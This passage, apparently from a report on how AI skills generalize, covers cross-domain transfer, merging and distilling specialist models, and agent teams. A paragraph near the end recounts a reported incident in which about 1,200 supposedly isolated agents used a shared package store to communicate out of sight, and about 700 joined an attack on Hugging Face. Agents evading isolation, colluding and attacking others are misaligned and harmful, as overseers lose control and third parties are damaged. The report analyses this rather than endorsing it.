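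| Test | Qwen3-14B, 2025 | Qwen3-14B, 2026 | Gemma 3 12B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Graduate-level science | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Healthcare exams | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Common sense about time | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |

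In the 2026 experiment, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, and Gemma improved on four. Although both models were trained on the same problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests.

The planning row also shows how unreliable a gain can be. The trained Qwen models reached almost the same score, 65.4% in 2025 and 66.1% in 2026. Most of the difference between the gains of +54.7 and +11.8 comes from the untrained model's score, which was 10.7% in 2025 and 54.3% in 2026. A model can fail a test because it doesn't put its answer where the marking program looks for it, and training in any subject may fix that. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) similarly reports that a model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after it learned to imitate examples, largely because it began to follow the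 answer format.

To explain why the same training helps some tasks and harms others, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the methods Qwen used before and after training. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training mostly changed how often the model chose each method, although 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts.

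In one mathematical account, training keeps only the strategies that earn the most reward on the practice problems, and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. Suppose a model uses algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and rough estimation 20%, and only algebra and search are rewarded. In the limiting case, algebra rises to 62.5% (50 / 80) and search to 37.5% (30 / 80), while estimation disappears. The model then gets better at a planning task that needs search, but can no longer answer a business question that needs a rough estimate, which it could sometimes answer before. Real training doesn't go that far, but it can still make useful methods rarer. After training, Qwen's success rate on AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.7% to 33.5% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 90% to 83.3% with 1,024 attempts.

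### Mixing the fields

These experiments compare a model before and after mathematics training, so they measure whether that training affects performance in other fields. They don't compare joint training with single-field training, as the definition of transfer requires. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) come closer to that comparison in *Can One Domain Help Others?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, alone and in combination. The differences below are each joint score minus the corresponding single-field score. The code figure for training on all three fields is derived from the overall average.

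| Field tested | Score after training on that field alone | With mathematics added | With code added | With puzzles added | With both others added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.5 | – | −0.3 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| Code | 74.0 | +1.1 | – | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Puzzles | 62.0 | −12.2 | −6.8 | – | −12.3 |

Training on puzzles slightly improved performance in mathematics, but training on mathematics made performance on puzzles much worse. Averages over the three fields hide this. The model trained on all three had the best overall score, 56.6, because it was reasonably good at each, although a model specialized in puzzles would easily beat it at puzzles.

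The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, so the small gains could come from extra training. The mixed model may also have had about half as much practice on each puzzle, which could explain some of the large loss. Whenever mathematics was in the mixture, Li and colleagues used their settings for mathematics, which specify 12 passes through the data, while their settings for puzzles alone specify 25.

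Training can have an even larger effect on a field it leaves out. Training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered the average coding score from 67.5 to 44.9, though training on puzzles alone raised it to 71.4. A company that tunes a general model for two new jobs could therefore make it worse at a third job that the company isn't monitoring.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained separate models on 3,000 examples from each of six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation, which here means working out what a program does without running it. They also trained models on all 18,000 examples together. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any of the other fields. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the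 models were trained on those fields directly.

The mixed models usually matched the single-field ones and sometimes beat them, with little sign of interference. But they had six times as many examples in total, so the comparison tests the effect of adding data rather than dividing a fixed amount among fields. Training on harder mathematics problems instead of the full range raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on simple programming tasks from 82.3% to 73.1%.

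Cheng, Hao and colleagues think that mathematics, code and science gained from training on other fields because the original model's training data already included so much of them. Reinforcement learning in any subject could then bring out that knowledge, while less familiar fields required new learning. If they are right, transfer is weakest where sectors most need it. A radiology company that is short of scans can't count on training a model on algebra to make up for them. The robot results are more encouraging, but the borrowed data came largely from other robots, which is a much smaller change than moving from algebra to radiology.

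### Do scores rise everywhere at once?

Benchmark scores do tend to rise together, which is why Krakauer found a strong common factor behind them, though a weaker one among later models. The usual model behind such an analysis is

score of model *m* on test *t* = *a*ₜ + *b*ₜ × *g*ₘ + an unexplained remainder

where *g*ₘ is the model's general strength, *a*ₜ sets the test's average difficulty and *b*ₜ is how strongly that test reflects general strength. It is tempting to read a large common factor as evidence that skills support one another, but it can appear without any transfer at all.

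Scores in different fields can rise together even when learning one field doesn't help with another. A company could build separate models for tax questions and chess, and give both more computing power each year. If the tax model scored 40, 50 and 60 over three years and the chess model scored 25, 40 and 55, the scores would be perfectly correlated, though neither model had learned anything from the other. The same can happen inside one model. A developer that doubles its compute and also buys more legal text, more code and more medical questions will probably raise the scores in all three fields, even if each improved only because of its own new data. Nor is a weaker common factor among later models evidence that training in one field harms performance in another, since developers may have put their effort into different subjects.

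Scores can also rise together from very different levels. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In a July 2025 comparison, METR found horizons of roughly one to three hours or more for software, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at a similar rate. An office whose work consists of clicking through old booking software would therefore have seen little benefit at that point, despite the similar rate of improvement.

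The broadest evidence on ordinary work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which covers 6,648 tasks from the O*NET database. The researchers prepared 12,078 specific examples of these tasks and gave each to five of 41 language models. People experienced in the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Models reached that level 60% of the time. They matched an average worker 49.7% of the time and did better than one 27% of the time.

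Success rates by occupational group ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The study included only tasks where GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, which helps explain why repair ranked above law. For a heating engineer, such a task might be writing up a fault report rather than repairing a boiler. The results therefore apply to the written parts of many jobs and are weak evidence about whole jobs or sectors.

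Mertens and colleagues found that AI progress is like a rising tide, which gradually lifts performance on many tasks, rather than a crashing wave, which suddenly overwhelms a narrow set of them. Models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take people ten times as long. Leading models from 2025 outperformed those from 2023 and 2024 by a similar amount on short and long tasks. On tasks of about an hour and a half, leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

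Success on METR's software tasks falls steeply as tasks get longer, which looks more like a wave. This is probably due largely to the kind of work, since a program with one wrong step may not run, while a long report with a weak paragraph may still be acceptable. The difference also makes doubling times hard to compare. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than most estimates for software. But success in their data falls so gradually with task length that handling tasks more than 40 times as long is equivalent to a rise of only ten percentage points in the success rate, or one more usable answer in ten.

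This broad rise doesn't show how much training on one field improved results in others. Newer models had different training data and methods from older ones, and often more compute. The study separates newer models from larger ones, and both did better, but no two of its models differ only in the fields they were trained on. A direct test would be to train two large models with the same compute, leave all computer code out of one, and compare them on law and medicine. Khandelwal and colleagues note that developers keep the details of how they train frontier models as trade secrets, so outsiders can't easily make this comparison with existing products.

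## Merging separately trained specialists into one model

Developers who want one model to be good at several fields can train a separate specialist for each field and then combine the finished models, instead of training one model on all the fields at once. They copy a general model once for each field, train each copy in its own field, combine the copies into a single model, and then repair whatever got worse along the way.

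Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, trained and merged specialists twice to build its 111-billion-parameter model Command A. According to *Command A* (2025), the company first taught a base model to follow instructions, then trained six copies of it as specialists in code, mathematics, safety, multilingual work, long documents, and answering questions from retrieved documents. It merged the six, trained six copies of the merged model further with reinforcement learning, and merged those. A final "polishing" stage fixed faults that merging had introduced and improved the writing style.

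Separate training suits how these companies work, because each field needs different practice. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but a coding agent needs a safe copy of a software project to work on, and creative writing needs a judge with a list of criteria. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds that when all fields share one training run, a problem in one field forces developers to restart training for all of them, whereas with separate specialists they restart only the affected one.

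### Adding the specialists' changes together

Weight merging works directly on a model's parameters, also known as its weights. It adds the specialists' changes to the base model:

merged = base + Σ λᵢ × (specialistᵢ − base)

The part in brackets is what training changed in specialist *i*, and λᵢ sets how much of that change to keep.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with base values (2, 5). Training turns one copy into a law specialist with weights (4, 6) and another into a coding specialist with weights (0, 8). The changes are (+2, +1) and (−2, +3). If each λ is ½, the merged model is (2, 7), the average of the two specialists. The two changes to the first weight cancel, returning it to its base value, so the merged model loses whatever each specialist learned by changing it. Raising each λ to 1 gives (2, 9). The first weight is still 2, and the second is higher than in either specialist.

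A λ of 1 works well when the specialists change different weights. If the law specialist were (4, 5) and the coding specialist (2, 8), adding both changes in full would give (4, 8). Averaging the two specialists would give (3, 6.5), which keeps only half of each change, and with six specialists it would keep a sixth. Real models have billions of weights that affect one another, so developers usually have to find good values of λ by trial and error.

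Cohere chose the λs by hand, making them add up to 1. Raising a specialist's λ usually improved the merged model in that field, but the damage to other fields was much harder to predict. Cohere left specialists out of the merge one at a time to find out which ones were harming others. Some of these "collisions" arose only because two specialists formatted similar answers differently. Cohere therefore added a little data from other fields to each specialist's training, and concluded that keeping the specialists consistent mattered more than maximizing each one's performance. Merging took little computing power, but testing each candidate took a lot because the company tracked 500 measures of performance.

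The finished model scored 80.0% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. On most maths and reasoning tests, the merged model scored within a few percentage points of the specialists.

Developers can also calculate the merged weights instead of searching for them. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts with two specialists built from the open model Olmo 3 7B, one for maths and one for code. Each specialist processes its own correct answers once, while software records statistics about the inputs to every layer. Solving a set of linear equations for each layer then gives the merged model without further training. The merged model kept most of each specialist's gains across five maths tests and two coding tests.

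### Keeping the parts and adding a router

Changes cancel in a merge because all the specialists have to share one set of weights. Mixture-of-experts assembly avoids some of this cancellation by keeping certain layers from each specialist as separate sections of a larger network. A router then sends each token to some of these sections. In the two-weight example, the model would store both (4, 6) and (0, 8), and the router would choose between them. It might send most of a software contract to the law section and a snippet of code within it to the coding section.

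According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the general approach of training experts in parallel and then combining them dates back to 2022. Router-based assembly still requires some joint training, because the router needs examples from every field to learn where to send them. The developer also has to merge or choose between the layers that don't stay separate.

The main drawback of keeping some parameters separate is memory use. If each specialist has 7 billion parameters and 5 billion of them stay separate, combining six specialists gives a model with 32 billion parameters (2 + 6 × 5), while merging their weights gives one with 7 billion. Cohere also mentions memory as a reason to merge specialists instead of keeping several models and sending each request to one of them.

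The term "expert" can be misleading, since the experts in a mixture-of-experts model needn't be specialists that developers trained separately. Xiaomi's language model MiMo-V2-Flash has 256 experts in nearly every layer and uses eight of them for each token, but Xiaomi trained them all together from random starting values. To add specialist skills in maths, coding and search, the company trained separate copies of the whole model and combined them by distillation.

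### Training a student on the specialists' answers

Distillation combines the specialists' behavior without combining their weights. In the simplest version, each specialist answers many questions in its field, and the developer keeps the good answers and trains a single "student" model on them. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, trained specialists in reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, and *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes how the company distilled them into one model that can reason at length or answer immediately.

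DeepSeek used more specialists, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists their six fields: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding as an agent, and searching as an agent. The company trained all the specialists from the same base model and used their answers to train a student model, which performed "only marginally below" them. Further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap. This stage covered reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, so some of the final model's ability comes from joint training.

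A student that learns from recorded answers sees only situations that a specialist got into. Suppose a coding specialist always opens the right file first. The student may open the wrong one, and it has no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student attempt each task itself, while a specialist in that field rates every token it writes:

signal = log(specialist's probability for the token / student's probability for the token)

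If the student writes "delete" after giving it a probability of 0.6, and the specialist would have given it 0.1, the signal is log(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.8, and training makes "delete" less likely there. If the student gave a word 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.8, the signal is +1.4 and the word becomes more likely. If both models give a word the same probability, the signal is zero. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) notes that this method adds overhead because the student has to keep producing new attempts and, for agent tasks, needs a live environment to make them in.

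### How much of the specialists' skill survives

Ma and colleagues, who work mostly at Xiaomi and Peking University, compared these methods using the same specialists. They started with a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained one copy in maths, one in following instructions and one in software engineering. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement the combined model kept:

share kept = (combined score − starting score) / (specialist's score − starting score)

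A share of 1 means the merged model matches the specialist, and a share of 0 means it does not improve on the starting model. The table averages the two maths tests and the two instruction tests, and the last column averages the shares for the three fields.

| Method | Maths | Instructions | Software | Share of gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Each specialist in its own field | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
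| Average of the weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Weighted sum of the changes | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Distillation from recorded answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| Joint training, no specialists | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| One field after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |

Averaging three models keeps a third of each model's weight changes, and here it also kept about a third of the gains. That match may be partly luck, because skills don't have to grow in proportion to weight changes. Still, it suggests that dilution caused much of the loss. The weighted sum did far better, although Cohere had found that a similar method was not significantly better than averaging. Cohere had tuned each model's share of the average by hand and trained its specialists to be compatible, which may explain the difference.

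Training on recorded answers worked well for following instructions but kept only 65% of the gain in software engineering. This fits the idea that student models trained this way struggle to recover from their own mistakes, since fixing software takes many steps and an early error affects all the later ones.

Joint training, which produces no separate specialists, came second. On-policy distillation reached the specialists' level with about 25,000 to 30,000 examples in two of the fields, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per field to get close. But the distillation count excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 attempts used to train each specialist. For these three fields, the main advantage of specialists therefore seems to be that teams can work on them independently.

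Xiaomi used on-policy distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash itself, which has 309 billion parameters. Its specialists covered search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on twelve tests, and these are the seven for which a specialist was the best teacher:

| Test | Kind of task | Before combining | Best specialist | Combined model | Difference from specialist |
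|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 | Competition maths | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench | Customer service with tools | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | Customer service with tools | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
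| BrowseComp | Searching the web | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

The combined model is close to the specialists on six of the seven tests. The exception is web search, where the specialist had gained 9.2 points and the combined model kept only 2.9 of them (32%). This contradicts Xiaomi's claim that its method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains". Ma and colleagues' later table for the same model doesn't show this loss because it covers only specialists trained by reinforcement learning, and the search specialist had learned from examples.

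Combining specialists can also damage skills that none of them covers. On the other five tests in Xiaomi's report, the best available teacher was the starting model itself. This should have kept performance steady, but the creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. *Branch and Consolidate* describes a similar safeguard. It first merges the specialists' weights, then uses a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher during distillation so that the student doesn't drift too far from it.

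The models in newer reports combine from two to more than ten specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one specialist for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five, for software engineering, agentic reasoning, using a computer terminal, web programming and general knowledge. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and DeepSeek's V4 model had more than ten, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). All four models used on-policy distillation.

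*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. They are too large to fit on the processors together, so the developers keep them in ordinary memory and load one at a time. Only one specialist rates each of the student model's attempts, so adding another field doesn't increase the computing needed to rate a given number of attempts. But each field then gets fewer attempts unless the developers lengthen the training.

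A failed attempt shows how much distillation depends on the length of training. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the developers of Metis-1.6 distilled four specialists into one model, but it didn't match the best results of the reasoning and agent specialists. Its AIME score without extended reasoning rose from 0% to 3.33%, or one question in 30. This is weak evidence against distillation because the developers made only one update to the weights, at a tenth of the intended rate. They now recommend 40 to 80 updates at the full rate.

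Researchers still disagree about which method is best. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study that found that well-tuned distillation from recorded answers worked as well as on-policy distillation, and that weight merging recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* cites another that found the benefits of merging less reliable in large language models. Ma and colleagues' ranking favours their own method. Differences of a few percentage points between methods could easily change with other models or settings.

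### Preserving skills and gaining new ones

Most of these scores measure how well a combined model preserves what its specialists could already do. Synergy requires the combined model to do better than its parts would separately. An average over fields can hide the difference. Suppose a maths specialist scores 80 in maths and 30 in code, and a coding specialist scores 40 and 70. A merged model that scores 75 and 65 averages 70, compared with 55 for each specialist, but each specialist still does better in its own field. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* reports that its merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist, but this would also be true in the example, so the average alone does not show synergy.

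None of the results above shows a combined model beating every specialist in its own field. Xiaomi's model came closest, with higher scores on five of the seven tests, but most of its leads were under one point. On AIME, a difference of 0.2 points is far less than one question. Xiaomi's standard method also rewards the student for correct final answers, in addition to using the specialists' ratings. The student may therefore have overtaken some specialists through extra practice rather than by combining their skills.

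Ma and colleagues also tried a second round. They trained new maths and instruction specialists from the combined model, then distilled these specialists back into it. The combined model's share of the original specialists' gains rose from 94% to 99%. The new specialists reached 103% on the same measure, so the combined model was again slightly behind the models it learned from. In this experiment, training the specialists raised performance, and combining them preserved most of the increase.

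A combined model might still do something that no specialist can, such as finding an error in a contract's payment formula and writing a program to correct past invoices. Separate tests of maths, coding and conversation can't show this, because each mainly needs one specialist's skill. A better test would use tasks that need two fields and compare the combined model with both specialists and with a model trained on both fields together. It should also let the specialists pass work to each other, as they could in a team of agents.

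Cohere reports something close to synergy. Its reasoning specialists had also become better at coding and handling structured data, and the company's qualitative judgement is that these gains added to those of the other specialists in the final model. But the reasoning specialists made these gains before the merge, so they are evidence of transfer within a single model as much as of a benefit from combining several.

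### Why a common starting model matters

Cohere, DeepSeek and Xiaomi each trained their specialists from a single general model, so the specialists were never independent narrow systems. Cohere's starting model could already follow general instructions, and Cohere chose this approach partly because merging worked better that way. Xiaomi's starting model averaged 74.7 on the seven tests in the table and its combined model averaged 79.4, so most of the combined model's ability on those tests was there before the final distillation. Xiaomi had trained the base model on 27 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, code and other text, and then on answers that included some from earlier specialists.

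A shared origin also helps explain why combining models works. The formula for weight merging subtracts the base model's weights from each specialist's, which makes sense only if the models have the same design and corresponding weights do similar jobs. A hospital's scan reader and a bank's fraud detector meet neither condition. *Branch and Consolidate* similarly reports that merging works well when the models have stayed close to one another during training.

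On-policy distillation doesn't require the teacher and student to have identical designs, but it can fail when they are too different. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model of separate origin. At the start, its token probabilities differed from the student's nearly five times as much as the original specialist's did. The student's average maths score fell to 48.6, below the 50.0 it had before any distillation. In a second version, which used each teacher's 64 most likely tokens at every step, the student got less than 1% of the maths problems right.

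Recorded answers are more flexible because the student needs only the other model's text. Ma and colleagues' starting model had learned to follow instructions partly from answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has a different origin. But gpt-oss-120b is a general language model, and its answers contain explanations and reasoning that a student can learn from. A fraud detector gives only a score for each payment. A language model could learn to copy those scores, but its other abilities would have to come from its own training.

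## Combining skills through teams of agents

A program could send work to both a hospital's scan reader and a bank's fraud detector and use their answers, even though developers can't usefully merge the two models' weights. The models stay separate, so they can have different designs and owners. This is the most literal way to build a general system from narrow tools. It now usually involves agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, use tools such as a search engine, and react to the results.

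### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which general capability first appears in a network of agents that each lack it. Each agent would pass a task to whichever other agent had the best skills or tools for it, and agents would split up any task that none of them could do alone. The paper cites Drexler's collection of services as a forerunner. It makes an argument about safety and reports no experiments.

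They expect many agents because smaller and specialised models are cheaper than the best general one. The software around a model also specialises it. An agent whose instructions and checks follow the steps of a contract review may do that job better than other agents, and other jobs worse, even if they all run on the same model.

For example, a team of agents can write a financial report. Agent A, the coordinator, receives the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which is good at reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses those figures and Agent B's market news to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary. Together, the agents can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

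That example depends more on access than on skill. B has a search tool and D can run code, but an engineer could give both tools to one agent. The hypothesis is more convincing where nobody can do that, for instance because only a bank's own agent is allowed to read its customers' accounts.

Agents from different makers can work together only if they have a common way to exchange requests, which the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol aim to provide. Without a standard, connecting every pair in a group of 50 agents would take 1,225 separate connectors. With one, each agent needs only a single connector. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that the cost of integration will affect when agent networks develop as much as the agents' abilities do. The network could grow very fast if that cost falls to almost nothing. If it stays high, the network will stay sparse, and early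 spending on reorganisation may lower measured productivity before it pays off (the "productivity J-curve").

The main proposed sign of a patchwork AGI is a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Other proposed measures are the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the best teams can do, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether stable groups of agents with heavy traffic between them are forming. People could also belong to the network. It would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

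The main sign is too easy to satisfy if the team's members are limited by design, as in the financial example. A stricter test would compare the team with the best single model available, using all the team's tools and the same amount of computing.

The change could come gradually, as agents gain skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better coordinator. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) describes mathematically how both could happen. In its model, simple agents do better when they take complementary roles, and lasting roles appear once the product of four factors exceeds one. The factors are how long an agent's identity persists, how well it can process signals, how reliable those signals are, and how strong the shared rules are. Depending on the rules, roles can emerge one after another or all at once. The model's agents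 are equations, so the paper shows that such a threshold is possible, but not that language-model agents have one.

### When a team beats a better worker

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give the clearest account of why a team can outperform a worker who is better than any of its members. Their example involves two skills, coding and writing, and a job that needs both. They measure competence by the harmonic mean of the two scores:

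competence = 2 / (1 / coding + 1 / writing)

Competence here is the harmonic mean of the coding and writing scores, which is the *p* = −1 average from the coherence-based measure of AGI. It suits this job because good code is much less useful when its documentation is unreadable. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1) = 1.8, as does a writer with the reverse scores. For a team, the formula uses the members' average score in each skill. Three coders and three writers average 5 in both, so the team's competence is 5 rather than 9, because only half the members are good at each skill.

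An AI that scores 4 on both skills has a competence of 4, more than twice that of either person, so any test that compared them one at a time would rank it first. But the balanced team still beats it if both sides coordinate equally well. Adding copies of the AI doesn't help, because any number of workers with scores of (4, 4) still average (4, 4). Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage "mosaic intelligence".

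This supports the patchwork hypothesis by showing how a group can have a breadth that its members lack. It also shows that the hypothesis depends on agents having different strengths, so a thousand copies of one model would not form a patchwork.

### Coordination as a separate ability

Teams also gain from dividing up the work and lose time keeping one another informed. The example covers this with a second number, coordination, which measures how well members build on each other's work:

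output per member = *L* × e^(1.75*m* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

Here *L* is competence, *m* is the number of members and *c* is their average coordination. The middle part is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly in a small team and then levels off. The last part is the net effect of having more colleagues. If *c* is below 1, it gets smaller as the team grows, so output per member peaks at

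best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

The people in the example have a *c* of 0.75, which makes six the best team size. The table compares teams of six at that level of coordination. The two AI rows use the same formula.

| Team of six | Average skills | Competence | Output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six coders | (9, 1) | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Three coders and three writers | (5, 5) | 5 | 13.8 |
| Six copies of an AI scoring 4 | (4, 4) | 4 | 11.0 |
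| Six copies of an AI scoring 6 | (6, 6) | 6 | 16.5 |

Coordination changes the best team size, whereas competence raises output at every size without changing which is best. Someone good at coordination can therefore be valuable even with no other talent. Imas and colleagues add a coordinator who scores only 1 on both skills but 0.97 on coordination. This person would produce about 2.4 units alone, but joining the six specialists raises the team's total from 82.7 to 91.0.

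The best team size rises steeply as coordination approaches 1, from about 11 at 0.85 to 34 at 0.95. Above 1 there is no best size, because each extra member raises everyone's output, so in a big enough market one enormous team would beat any number of small ones. Doubling a large team cuts output per member by about 16% at 0.75 but raises it by about 3.5% at 1.05.

Copies of one model might coordinate better than people. They share the same weights, can pass on their complete working notes, and have no careers to protect. In the example, copies of the AI that scores 4 match the balanced human team once their coordination reaches about 0.85. If a person and a copy cost the same, all twelve of the economy's coders and writers lose their jobs at that point, even though the AI has not improved at coding or writing.

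These thresholds come from a formula that its creators describe as "a little 'ad hoc'", and they stress that the results aren't forecasts. The formula also represents coordination with a single number, even though agents might share files perfectly and still misunderstand who is doing what. But it does identify two things to look for in experiments: whether agents bring different skills, and whether output per agent rises or falls as the team grows.

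### When extra agents help and when they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four. They gave both the same instructions, tools and total step limit, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (eight models on two of them), for 260 combinations in total.

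There were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent handed out the work and checked it. In a decentralised team, the agents discussed the task in rounds until they agreed. A hybrid team had a coordinator and some direct discussion. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by the single agent and by the first three kinds of team, averaged over the models.

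| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior financial analysis | 34.9 | About 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8 | About 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Common office tasks | 62.9 | About 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 | – |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

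Across all benchmarks and team types, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but this average hides large differences between tasks. Financial analysis suited teams because its parts are separate. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the official filings and a third could assess the effects on operations, while a lone agent had to do these one by one and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages between agents used up steps the team needed.

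Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of tasks, but their own results fit this rule of thumb only loosely. Decentralised teams did slightly better than one agent on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%. Single agents scored almost the same in financial analysis and typed commands, yet adding a coordinator raised the financial analysis score by 81% and lowered the typed command score by 19%. Whether a task splits into separate parts seems to be a better guide to the value of extra agents than how hard the task is for one agent. The results for software and typed commands come from only 20 tasks each, so the smaller differences there may be due to chance.

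The financial result comes close to testing the example that Tomašev and colleagues give, and it partly supports them. Teams did much better, but single agents with the full set of tools completed about a third of the tasks, so the ability didn't exist only in teams. Each team in this comparison used one model throughout, so its members had no complementary skills beyond their assigned roles. The gains came from dividing up the work, which the middle part of the coordination formula covers, rather than from combining different specialist abilities.

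### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of work by agent teams built with seven popular software frameworks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. They also noted that using teams often brought minimal gains on popular benchmarks.

Imas and colleagues cite this work's finding that teams fail on 41% to 87% of tasks as evidence of poor coordination. The failure rate alone can't show that, because single agents, which have no teammates to coordinate with, failed on 37% to 68% of tasks in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of over 200 of the records attributed 42% of failures to specification, such as ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles. Another 37% came from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from inadequate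 checking. Whoever set up the team was therefore partly responsible for the largest group of failures.

Later work attributes more of the failures to the agents' discussions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and found that initial mistakes mattered less than the team's failure to correct them, check the work and reach agreement. The moderator or the chain of command failed in 43% of these runs, though a run could have several faults.

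Another widely repeated figure comes from Kim and colleagues, who report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones. This measures the extra computing caused by coordination failures, which they estimated from the agents' transcripts. When they counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification figure also did not help predict performance once they accounted for other measures of coordination.

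Agents can sometimes coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues recount that during security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a shared store of software packages and used it to improvise a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents shared false beliefs about how the test was scored and neglected their assigned tasks. It is also an example of the unplanned network that Tomašev and colleagues worry about. The incident shows that agents can organise on a large scale without a designed protocol, but it doesn't show that organising gave them general capability.

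### Larger teams

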